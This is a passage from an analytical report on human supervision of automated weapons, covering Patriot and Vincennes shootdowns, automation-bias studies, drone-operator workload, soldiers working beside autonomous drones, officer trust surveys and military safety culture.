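American Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the invasion, and two of these were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It also counted a third case of friendly fire, in which an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each threatening missile, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to lead to an attack on a friendly aircraft eventually.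 The board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the encrypted identification system, which it said had already performed poorly in many training exercises.

The crews' training was partly to blame. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that this knowledge never reached the crews' training. Without it, crews could not match their trust to the system's error rate. Patriot units instead learned a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

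After White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, first withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This was an institutional form of algorithm aversion, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. It also tried replacing the two people in a van who made these decisions with a larger command post, modelled on those in warships. But when a unit tested this post along with new software, mistaken engagements like those of 2003 were still far too common. The unit hadn't reached the skill levels its training was supposed to produce, so the test was a better measure of the Army's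 training than of the new equipment. Ten years later, according to Hawley, training was still not much longer, and similar errors still occurred when tests departed from their scripts.

### The Vincennes: correct data, wrong conclusion

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combines radar with computers that track many targets at once. It worked as its designers intended and recorded accurate data, but people in the ship's combat centre got the facts wrong.

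In an endorsement included in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, reconstructs the decision to fire. The airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. A sailor detected an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had pointed his equipment at the airfield, and it didn't follow the airliner automatically, so he may have picked up another aircraft's code. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

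The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide. Reports of the aircraft's altitude were correct until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a sailor announced that it was descending, as an attacker might, and three others supported him. The airliner was actually climbing. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first wrong report, when the airliner was above 13,000 feet.

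The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew's misreading of the data led Rogers to judge the aircraft a threat. Crowe doubted that the altitude alone would have settled whether it was one, because the aircraft was heading for the ship and hadn't answered any warnings. He defended the captain's decision and put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. His view deserves some caution because the American military was judging its own officers. But if he was right, the case is even stronger evidence against relying on a person in the loop, since a person with correct information would have fired anyway.

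A computer comparing two altitude readings would hardly have mistaken a climb for a descent, as the Vincennes crew did, so people sometimes cite the case as an argument for automation. But the most important question was the type of aircraft, which Aegis couldn't identify, and in the Patriot case the computer got a similar identification wrong.

### What experiments show

Experiments can show how often operators accept bad advice, at least in artificial tasks, but accidents can't, because nobody investigates the days when nothing goes wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is probably the largest such experiment on military decisions, a survey of about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

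Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, got advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 percent of the time.

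That figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it understates how often people gave way when the adviser disagreed. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the adviser contradicted the first answer in about half the rounds. Assuming that few people dropped an answer the adviser had confirmed, they gave way in nearly half of those disagreements.

The main finding is that people with some background in AI were the most likely to change their answer on an AI's advice. Background was measured by an index of what people knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and whether they had used it. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with some and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think the middle group knew enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise the technology's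 limits. Other effects were similarly modest. People who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with just over 25 percent for those who got none right. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised switching by less than 2 percentage points.

Switching was sometimes the right choice, because the advice was often correct. A better measure is the share of consequential switches that replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Among participants who had done badly in practice, this share rose from around 50 percent for those with the least AI background to nearly 70 percent for those with the most, which supports the idea that knowledge helps people tell good advice from bad. However, the fall to 16 percent depends on relatively few people, because three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the AI background index, where scores reached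 almost 0.9.

Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that the public differs from the military. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) addresses this by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with a demographically similar sample of the public from several countries. The cadets were better at matching their trust to the algorithm's quality and less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion. The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI can help, but calls its findings limited. West Point also selects its students carefully, so the cadets may have been better at this before they arrived.

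The cadets were also not Patriot operators, and neither experiment had participants use a machine that had been right for months, which is how real crews come to stop checking. Participants in the nine-country survey committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the computer's conclusion first. The survey may therefore underestimate automation bias in the field.

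### Twenty drones and one operator

Even an operator with perfect judgment needs time to check each target a machine proposes. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each drone proposes a target every 10 minutes. The operator then receives a proposal every 30 seconds on average. If a proper check takes a minute, the operator can properly check only half of them.

Suppose 5 percent of proposals are wrong. If the operator approves the other 60 unread, or if the drones attack unless somebody vetoes the attack, about three wrong attacks an hour go ahead without a check. If unread proposals expire, none of those wrong attacks happens, but the drones also pass up about 57 genuine targets an hour. A commander under attack will be tempted to let the unread proposals go ahead.

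Cutting the fleet to 10 drones gives the operator one proposal a minute, which solves the problem only if the proposals arrive at perfectly regular intervals. If they arrive at random, some come in bunches and the operator falls behind. For one-minute checks, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of *r* / (2(1 − *r*)) minutes before a check begins, where *r* is the share of the operator's time spent checking.

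| Drones | Proposals per hour | Time spent checking | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 8 | 48 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 9 | 54 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 10 | 60 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 20 | 120 | More than the operator has | Half are never checked |

A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 2 kilometres in a two-minute wait, so by the time the operator looks, the picture may be out of date. On these assumptions, one person can properly supervise perhaps five drones.

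More accurate software reduces the number of wrong attacks but makes each error harder to catch. If one in 1,000 of its proposals is wrong, an operator who reviews 120 an hour will see about one error in an eight-hour shift, after hundreds of correct proposals.

### Which remedies work

The best-known success of human supervision suggests that operators need reasons to question a machine and a separate source to check it against. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, described the case on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles to the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov. Petrov knew the system was new and might not work, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also called the operators of separate ground radars, who saw nothing.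 He reported a malfunction, although he later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. The Patriot crews had been taught not to doubt their system, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had no good second source to check it against.

**Training** has the most support, but less than its popularity suggests. The survey and the West Point study both link knowledge of AI to better use of its advice, but neither measured the effect of training. An Army board criticised Patriot crews' training for "rote drills", and the Defense Science Board wanted exercises with confusing situations and surprises that crews hadn't been briefed on. Such exercises make sense because a crew that has never seen the computer make a mistake has had no practice in catching one. But simulators can't easily reproduce the extreme situations in which intervention matters most. Hawley writes that he is no longer sure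 what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon.

**Clearer displays** would probably have helped on the Vincennes. Crowe suggested showing on the ship's large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and separating vital information from the rest. His suggestion is sensible but untested. He based it on a partial reconstruction that he and the defence secretary watched in a mock-up of the Aegis system, with what he called "inexperienced eyes". Displaying a wrong classification more clearly wouldn't have saved the Tornado. To save it, the screen would have had to show the evidence behind the label, such as the aircraft's speed and height and how closely they fit the criteria, and the crew would have needed time to read it.

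The arithmetic clearly supports giving each operator fewer drones, but this addresses only one cause of missed errors, which is too many proposals to review. Patriot crews faced nine real missiles in about 30 days, and their problem was long stretches with nothing to do. Fewer drones per operator also means more operators, and armies are already short of them.

A short **forced pause** would probably have saved the Tornado. Putting launchers on standby was also a forced pause, but it failed to save White, apparently because the order that ended the pause also let the system fire. A pause should therefore end with a separate decision to attack, and the weapon should hold fire unless someone makes that decision. The pause should also give the operator something to do, such as identifying the target from the video before the software's label appears.

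Patriot crews could rarely wait, because a real missile would have hit them or the troops they were protecting. A drone circling above a parked truck can often wait a minute, and its designers can make it hold fire until the operator has finished checking.

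## Soldiers and pilots working alongside autonomous drones

An infantry soldier working near armed drones usually isn't operating them. The soldier can't see the operator's screen, may not know what software the drones are running, and often has no way to stop them. A pilot who flies with an uncrewed wingman, a jet drone that accompanies a crewed fighter, may be able to give it orders but has to fly the fighter at the same time. A drone's error could injure or kill either of them.

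### Why put people and armed drones together

The most obvious reason to pair soldiers and pilots with autonomous drones is that a machine can go first into a minefield or towards the enemy's air defences. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) points out that commanders owe it to their troops not to expose them to unnecessary risk. Drone wingmen also let an air force fly more aircraft, since it can build jets faster than it can train fighter pilots.

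A computer may also detect contradictions that tired people miss. After twenty hours without sleep, a platoon leader may forget that another platoon has moved onto the next ridge. Software that tracks every friendly radio would still show that platoon's position, if the radios were working.

In *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons*, David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, an American aerospace research group, argues that such weapons can improve compliance with the law of armed conflict if experienced operators use them within suitable control measures. The condition about operators doesn't cover people who happen to be nearby.

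The main danger for soldiers and pilots working alongside autonomous drones is fratricide. In Ukraine both armies drive T-72 tanks, so even perfect recognition of a T-72 doesn't show which side it belongs to. A drone launched from behind its own lines also passes over friendly soldiers before it reaches the enemy. If its software has a 2 percent chance of wrongly flagging each friendly soldier, and its errors are independent, it has an 87 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the first hundred. Designers can switch on the search only after the drone has crossed the front, but this requires knowing where the front is.

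An enemy can make this worse on purpose, for example by placing a decoy vehicle beside a friendly trench at night to draw the drone's attack onto the people inside.

Soldiers also rely on predicting what others in their unit will do. A machine gunner shifts fire when the squad reaches a certain wall because they have rehearsed it. If a drone pauses or changes course for reasons nobody can see, the squad has to keep its distance or watch the drone instead of the enemy. *Conscientious Centaurs* warns that troops who become "enmeshed" with machines may also suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress at having taken part in something that violates their conscience, even if a machine made the decision.

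### Ray Ramos's firefight

In August 2009, Ray Ramos's platoon of US Army Rangers was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. It had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported movement, a machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos gave permission to fire. They hit the wrong position, wounding one Ranger with a gunshot and nearly blinding another with a ricochet.

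Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, concludes that machines should inform the decision to kill in close ground combat but never make it. He accepts that software combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome of the shooting in the title. But a child crouching by a road could be playing, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers infer which from context and behaviour, while a computer only compares pixels with learned patterns, and that more data won't fix this. He thinks autonomous weapons may work where there is less clutter, such as at high altitude or on the open ocean.

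The firefight is an odd example for this argument, because elite soldiers with good equipment used their judgment and shot their own side. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) complains that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally, and he calls such critiques "anthropocentric". Ramos is too honest to make that comparison, but his example supports the other side.

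It isn't very good evidence for the other side either. A machine that received the same intercepts and reports of movement might well have fired too, and sooner. The reports seemed to confirm one another, much as they did in the Patriot shootings, but movement alone didn't show who was moving. Ramos apparently didn't know where the other Rangers were, which suggests that the problem, at least that day, was partly a lack of data. A shared map of friendly positions might have solved it without handing the decision to fire to a machine.

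The panicked radio call Ramos remembers is one detail that favours having people do the shooting, because a human platoon can stop firing as soon as it hears such a call. A drone can stop only if it has a working link and its designers have given it a way to respond. Ramos also told his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his own, which is admirable, but a commander who launches a drone could take responsibility in the same way.

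The example of the child by the road supports Ramos much better than the firefight does, because it depends on judging what somebody intends, which a map can't show. Someone would still have to measure whether software is worse at this than exhausted soldiers. Predictions about what AI can't do have often proved wrong. Robert Sparrow admitted in a 2023 debate with Paul Scharre that a few years earlier he would have said good AI-written philosophy essays were 30 years away.

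Ramos also draws his dividing line in a questionable place. The Patriot batteries that killed three friendly airmen in 2003 were firing into the sky, which he considers low in clutter. It was dangerous because friendly aircraft were flying where the crews expected missiles. But some ground between two armies contains hardly anyone except the enemy. Much of the drone war in Ukraine happens in such places, which are well beyond rifle range and are neither close combat nor open ocean.

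Another approach draws the line by target. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the Red Cross committee's law blog, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. The ban would forbid a drone that hunts sailors in open water, which a rule based on clutter might allow. But it wouldn't necessarily stop a drone that hunts armoured vehicles in a street battle, even though that drone would greatly endanger soldiers sheltering behind their own vehicle.

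### Centaurs and minotaurs

Scharre coined the term "centaur warfighting" for teams in which people direct machines, like a human head on a horse's body. His example is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It can fire without human help, but according to Sparrow and Henschke, US doctrine requires a person to authorise each target to reduce the risk of friendly fire.

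Sparrow and Henschke expect many future teams to resemble the Minotaur instead, with a bull's head on a man's body. Software can already combine data from many sensors to identify and rank targets, while robots struggle with mud and rubble and can't easily load a gun or clear a building. An army that assigns each job to humans or machines according to which does it better will therefore have machines choosing targets and people doing physical work such as carrying shells. Amazon's warehouses already divide work this way, with an algorithm choosing each item and a worker with a handheld device fetching it.

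Soldiers can come under a machine's direction without anyone ordering it. A soldier whose headset marks a figure as a threat can ignore the warning. But if the headset has usually been right, and draws on drones the soldier can't see, ignoring it puts the rest of the squad at risk, so over time soldiers come to treat its advice as an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM and Phalanx crews are already "minotaurs", teams in which the machine directs the humans, because a person who is unlikely to overrule the machine isn't really directing it.

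They also argue for minotaurs on moral grounds, saying that as battles speed up, giving some command functions to AI will help prevent friendly fire and keep soldiers alive. The claim about friendly fire depends on the machine being able to locate friendly troops. A machine that can do so could warn a soldier who is aiming at them, or block the shot, without choosing anybody's targets. Blocking is risky, since a wrong position report might stop a soldier from returning fire, but it gives the machine much less authority than command does. The case for minotaurs therefore has to rest mainly on speed and on winning.

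One objection is that an AI commander might use people as cannon fodder. Sparrow and Henschke split this into two worries. The first is that the machine will waste lives, which is a doubt about its competence that evidence could eventually settle. The deeper worry is that no machine should have the authority to send people to their deaths, because it can't respect them as anything more than tools. They take this seriously but observe that human officers also use soldiers for larger purposes, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. They also think it is hard to justify letting machines kill people while forbidding machines to command them.

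Scharre and Sparrow (2023) debated the two models in *AI*, a podcast episode from the Army War College, and each made concessions. Scharre's image comes from chess, where for some years a person working with a computer could beat either one alone, but he acknowledged that chess programs are now so strong that the person just gets in the way. Sparrow said the answer depends on where the fighting takes place. He expects computers to take over combat decisions undersea and foresees few further generations of crewed fighter aircraft, but he finds it hard to imagine robots taking over infantry combat for a long time yet.

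Sparrow and Ramos largely agree on where machines can be used, but for different reasons. Ramos thinks machines can't judge what is happening in a ruined street, while Sparrow thinks they can't move through it. Robots that handled rubble better would resolve Sparrow's concern but not Ramos's.

War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, predicts that people working within machine-speed systems will bundle decisions, defer too much, change settings without permission or even deceive. For example, a squad that distrusts the route its software has chosen might report that it is following that route but take another. The software would then plan strikes using the wrong location for those soldiers.

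### Which machines officers trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed American officers studying there and at the Naval War College about military AI. The services draw their generals and admirals from these students. He gave each officer one of four scenarios or a neutral baseline. The scenarios varied whether the AI worked on battlefield tactics or overall strategy, and whether people or machines oversaw it.

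*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports that officers trusted and supported machine-run strategy least, with trust 18.8 percent lower and support 18.3 percent lower than in the baseline group. Strategy with human oversight lowered trust by 10.5 percent. Of the four scenarios, officers most supported tactics with machine oversight (minotaur warfare), and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

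Lushenko calls senior officers' support for AI capabilities they distrust a "trust paradox" and blames military culture. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Sparrow and Henschke, he argues that officers learn to support these capabilities because their leaders describe AI as game-changing. That may be right, but a more innocent explanation is that support depends on the alternatives as well as on trust, which he defines as the belief that a machine will perform reliably. A commander can reasonably support a robot that fails one time in five if the other option is to send a soldier across a minefield, though the soldier who has to walk beside the robot may disagree.

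Another survey that month asked nearly 100 officers at the same colleges to rate nine imaginary technologies each, with features that varied at random. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports average trust on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Person and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
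| Highest precision offered | 0.70 |
| Collects intelligence | 0.68 |
| Saves the fewest soldiers | 0.58 |
| Kills the most civilians | 0.47 |
| Under US regulation | 0.66 |
| Under international regulation | 0.67 |

Lushenko interprets these results as scepticism, but even fully autonomous technologies scored above the midpoint of the trust scale. Of the features in the table, only the highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust below the midpoint. Civilian deaths also affected the officers' trust more than the degree of human control did. Trust fell by 0.31 from the fewest deaths to the most, and by 0.09 from shared control to full autonomy.

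One officer wanted strike systems "without a human to hold accountable" to be more than 95 percent accurate. If that standard allows one wrong attack in 20, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 such strikes near a unit will go wrong, though it won't necessarily hit the unit.

A month later Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets training at universities to become officers. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, the cadets trusted AI partners more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. This is a little worrying, because new lieutenants will usually be much nearer to the drones than colonels are.

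None of these people had a real drone overhead. Lushenko acknowledges that his samples don't represent the whole military and that a questionnaire can't reproduce anxiety or lack of sleep. In the podcast, Adam Henschke adds that whether people trust a machine is separate from whether it deserves their trust. An army that raised its soldiers' trust without improving its drones would put the soldiers in more danger.

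### Keeping people safe near the drones

The simplest way to protect friendly troops is for a commander to mark an area on the map, keep them out of it, and allow the drones to attack only inside it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes the maker of autonomous quadcopters that Ukraine tested near Bakhmut as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". A commander could not safely use such a weapon without being sure that all friendly troops were outside the area.

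With a weapon like this, most of the human judgment goes into choosing the area and the time. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the Army War College, argues that US policy should define human judgment throughout an engagement and stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. For example, if the zone is badly drawn because the map omits a friendly patrol, an operator can't easily correct the error by watching the drone closely.

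The gap between the zone and the nearest troops must allow for outdated position reports. If a patrol last reported its position 15 minutes ago, it could be 1 kilometre away on foot at 4 kilometres an hour, or 10 kilometres away in vehicles at 40. The planner must also add the drone's navigation error, which may grow under jamming, and the reach of its warhead. Such margins are feasible when the enemy is far behind the front, but not in a firefight at 100 metres. Until software can reliably tell friend from foe, distance is the best protection available, and its absence is a more practical reason than Ramos's for keeping autonomous drones out of close combat.

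Identification signals could replace some of that distance. Each soldier would carry a tag that replies to a coded signal from the drone, much as friendly aircraft reply to a radar. But if each tag works 99 percent of the time, the chance that all the tags in a 30-person platoon work is only 74 percent. A drone that attacked everyone without a working tag would endanger at least one soldier on about one mission in four. The drone should not attack anyone whose tag replies, but the lack of a reply should never be enough to justify an attack, because it may only mean a fault, as it did with the Tornado, and because civilians don't carry tags. The enemy may also detect the replies, or capture a tag and use it.

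An abort command helps only if it arrives in time. A drone diving at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. In that time, a soldier would have to notice the drone, realise it was friendly and attacking the wrong people, and reach the operator, who might be supervising twenty drones. An abort button on the soldier's own radio would be faster, but an enemy who captured the radio could call off every attack.

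Jamming can block both kinds of abort command. Designers could make the drone attack only while it keeps receiving permission, so that it stops if the link is lost. But then a jammer can disarm it, which defeats much of the purpose of making it autonomous. Armies will have to choose between a drone that can't be called off when jammed and one that can't attack when jammed, and the choice should probably depend on how close their own troops are.

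Joint training teaches people where to stand, what the drone does when it loses its link and what it tends to misidentify. According to Defense One (2026), cadets in the West Point study were about twice as likely as members of the public to worry about AI's dangerous consequences, but also more likely to see strong benefits (87.7 percent compared with 72.5 percent). That combination is perhaps healthy in someone who has to work beside a drone.

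Training loses value when a drone's software changes. After a mid-air switch like the YFQ-44A's, a pilot who had learned to anticipate one company's software might be flying beside a drone running another's. An update that changes how a drone moves or chooses targets should therefore require new rehearsals, as a unit would rehearse with a new crew.

### Trials of uncrewed wingmen and ground robots

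The US Air Force is giving its drone wingmen authority in stages. It is testing Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, the type that crashed in April 2026. (The Y marks a prototype, and some reports omit it.) Anduril's jet first flew in October 2025. Losey (2025), in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*, notes the company's emphasis on "semiautonomous" piloting, a term that describes how the aircraft flies, not who would choose its targets.

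By September 2026 the General Atomics jet was flying with crewed fighters, but real trials of teamwork were still to come (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). In October an F-22 pilot controlled Anduril's jet from the cockpit, acting as a "quarterback" who gave high-level directives (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

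In November, drone wingmen running Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). General Atomics' jet then fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

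The order is sensible because each trial adds a difficulty while keeping the consequences of failure small. But a missile shot at a digital target in secluded airspace tests weapon release much more than the ability to tell a friendly jet from an enemy one. The trials also involved two aircraft types and more than one company's software, so no single wingman has passed all of them.

In the October flight, the F-22 pilot was clearly in control, as the human is in a centaur team. That control would be harder to maintain in combat. Even an operator with nothing else to do can properly check only a limited number of proposals, and a pilot evading a missile may not be able to check any. High-level directives reduce the pilot's work by leaving more decisions to the drone, which makes it more important for the pilot to know in advance how the drone will interpret them.

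The US Air Force's YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A drones will next fly in busier airspace at Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida. *Τα μη επανδρωμένα μαχητικά YFQ-42A και YFQ-44A της USAF* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) describes it as their first large exercise with crewed fighters. A good result would justify giving the drones somewhat more authority, but a gradual approach also needs a rule for withdrawing it. After a crash, a near miss or a major update, a drone wingman should lose some of its authority until it passes the relevant tests again.

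Ground robots face the harder terrain that Sparrow and Henschke describe, and some of their biggest successes have come without soldiers alongside them. In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said that it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using flying drones and explosive-laden ground robots, without sending infantry. Because no friendly soldiers took part in the assault, the robots could not hit any by mistake. Soldiers clearing a house beside an armed robot that picks its own targets would face that risk, and the robot could also trap them by stalling in a doorway.

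## Safety culture in armed forces

Safety culture is the shared habits and incentives that make an organisation look for hazards, report errors and stop when unsure, even when that is inconvenient. For example, an air force can take authority away from a drone wingman after a near miss only if somebody reports it. The pilot may be embarrassed to do so, and the squadron commander may be under pressure to keep flying.

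Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. They mainly blamed the operators, who had broken rules and disabled safety systems during a test. In 1992 the advisers also blamed designers and regulators. Under some conditions, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down briefly raised its power. Engineers had noticed this at another Soviet plant in 1983, but the Chernobyl crew didn't know how dangerous it was. The US Army similarly failed to give Patriot missile crews test results about misclassified aircraft.

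An organisation can have good safety rules and a poor safety culture. The US Navy requires warship crews to be certified in basic skills, but congressional auditors found that 37 percent of these certifications for cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired by June 2017. Two of the destroyers collided with merchant ships that summer, and 17 sailors died.

Armed forces can be cautious without having a good safety culture. The Air Force's restrictions on Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns were cautious, but they did nothing to improve the software or the training. An aircraft carrier with an excellent safety culture, by contrast, may land a jet every minute. Caution can even make flying more dangerous, because pilots who fly less to avoid accidents lose the practice that keeps them safe.

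### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought it had closed and cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow argues that such accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly linked, so that one failure causes the next before anyone can intervene. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare.

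Perrow doubts that backups and better management can solve the problem. A backup is one more part that can interact with the others. Managers also face a dilemma, because people need freedom to improvise when a system behaves unexpectedly, but a tightly linked system requires everyone to follow set procedures.

The US Navy's drone boats that idled off California in May 2025 were complex but loosely linked, so crews had all night to tow the drifting boats in. Crews would not have that time if thirty aircraft lost their software in flight. Two hostile drone fleets could form an even more tightly linked system, one that nobody designed. Paul Scharre, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, compares this to stock markets, where trading programs have set off sudden crashes by reacting to one another within milliseconds. Exchanges now halt trading when prices move too violently, but no comparable authority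 can pause the fighting between armies at war.

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company, all of which had far fewer accidents than seemed likely for the kind of work they did. On a carrier, several people watch each landing, and even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can stop one. In an often-told case, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the planes that were in the air to bases on land until the tool was found, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation.

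Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found many near misses in declassified documents. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

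Another of Sagan's cases supports Perrow's suspicion of backups. The Air Force kept a bomber circling above its missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could tell headquarters whether a loss of contact with the radar meant an attack. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the radar with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the base, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, which would have looked like an attack.

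Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better, partly because commands had played down or hidden some incidents and so couldn't learn from them. The Berkeley researchers replied that they had never promised perfect safety. The two theories are hard to test against each other, because every near miss is both a failure and a disaster that somebody averted. For armed forces, Perrow's theory is a reason to keep some systems simple or not build them, while the Berkeley work is a guide to running existing ones.

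### Submarines after the Thresher

On 10 April 1963, the Thresher, then the US Navy's most advanced submarine, sank about 200 miles off Massachusetts during a test dive. All 129 people aboard died. The Navy immediately limited how deep its other submarines could dive until it understood the cause.

The Thresher had just spent months in a shipyard for repairs and modifications. Workers there had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14 percent below standard. The submarine went to sea with most of the other joints untested. The court of inquiry thought a pipe had probably burst in the engine room.

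In response, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme deliberately limited to keeping the sea out of a submarine and enabling the crew to surface if water gets in. The Navy requires documentary evidence that every part that matters to either goal is sound. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, traces some metal back to the quarry it came from.

The programme also keeps authority over technical requirements away from the managers responsible for budgets and schedules. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), by the officer who held that authority, explained SUBSAFE to a congressional committee after NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia. According to Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has studied SUBSAFE, a programme manager may choose only among options that the technical authority has accepted, and a third office checks the evidence. The Navy also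 retells the story of the Thresher in training every year. In *USS Thresher*, Houston (2020), the admiral who then directed the Navy's undersea warfare division, calls the loss a pivotal moment for submarine safety and culture.

By NAVSEA's count, the United States lost 16 submarines outside combat between the start of the First World War and 1963, and has since lost only the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 without full SUBSAFE certification. This comparison slightly overstates the SUBSAFE programme's effect, because many of the early losses were primitive boats. A fairer baseline is the period from 1945 to 1963, when the Navy lost three submarines in 18 years. At that rate, it would have lost about ten more by now. Luck can't easily explain a gap that large, though better designs and a smaller fleet explain some of it.

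SUBSAFE has limits. In 2005 the submarine San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the crew brought the boat home, the kind of recovery the programme is meant to make possible. It did nothing to prevent the collision, because navigation is outside its scope. The programme also depends on people filling in its paperwork accurately. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls for about three decades, until a colleague noticed suspicious results in 2017.

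### The long fall in naval aviation accidents

The US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in accidents in 1954, more than two a day, and 39 in 1996. They flew less by 1996, but their rate of major accidents also fell, from more than 50 per 100,000 flight hours in the early 1950s to around 2 by the late 1990s.

Engineering was part of the reason. In the 1950s, carriers got angled decks, which let a pilot who missed the arresting wires take off again instead of crashing into the aircraft parked ahead. Jet engines also became more reliable. The Navy also changed how people worked. It standardised maintenance in 1959, and from 1961 it issued a common manual for each type of aircraft, to which any pilot could propose changes. Specialised squadrons began training pilots on a new type before they joined the fleet. Officers grade every carrier landing, and squadrons post the grades where everyone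 can see them.

After a serious crash, investigators run a legal inquiry, which can lead to punishment, and a separate safety inquiry. Safety investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements against them, so a mechanic can admit to skipping a step. The Navy also collected anonymous reports of close calls and published some of them in its safety magazine.

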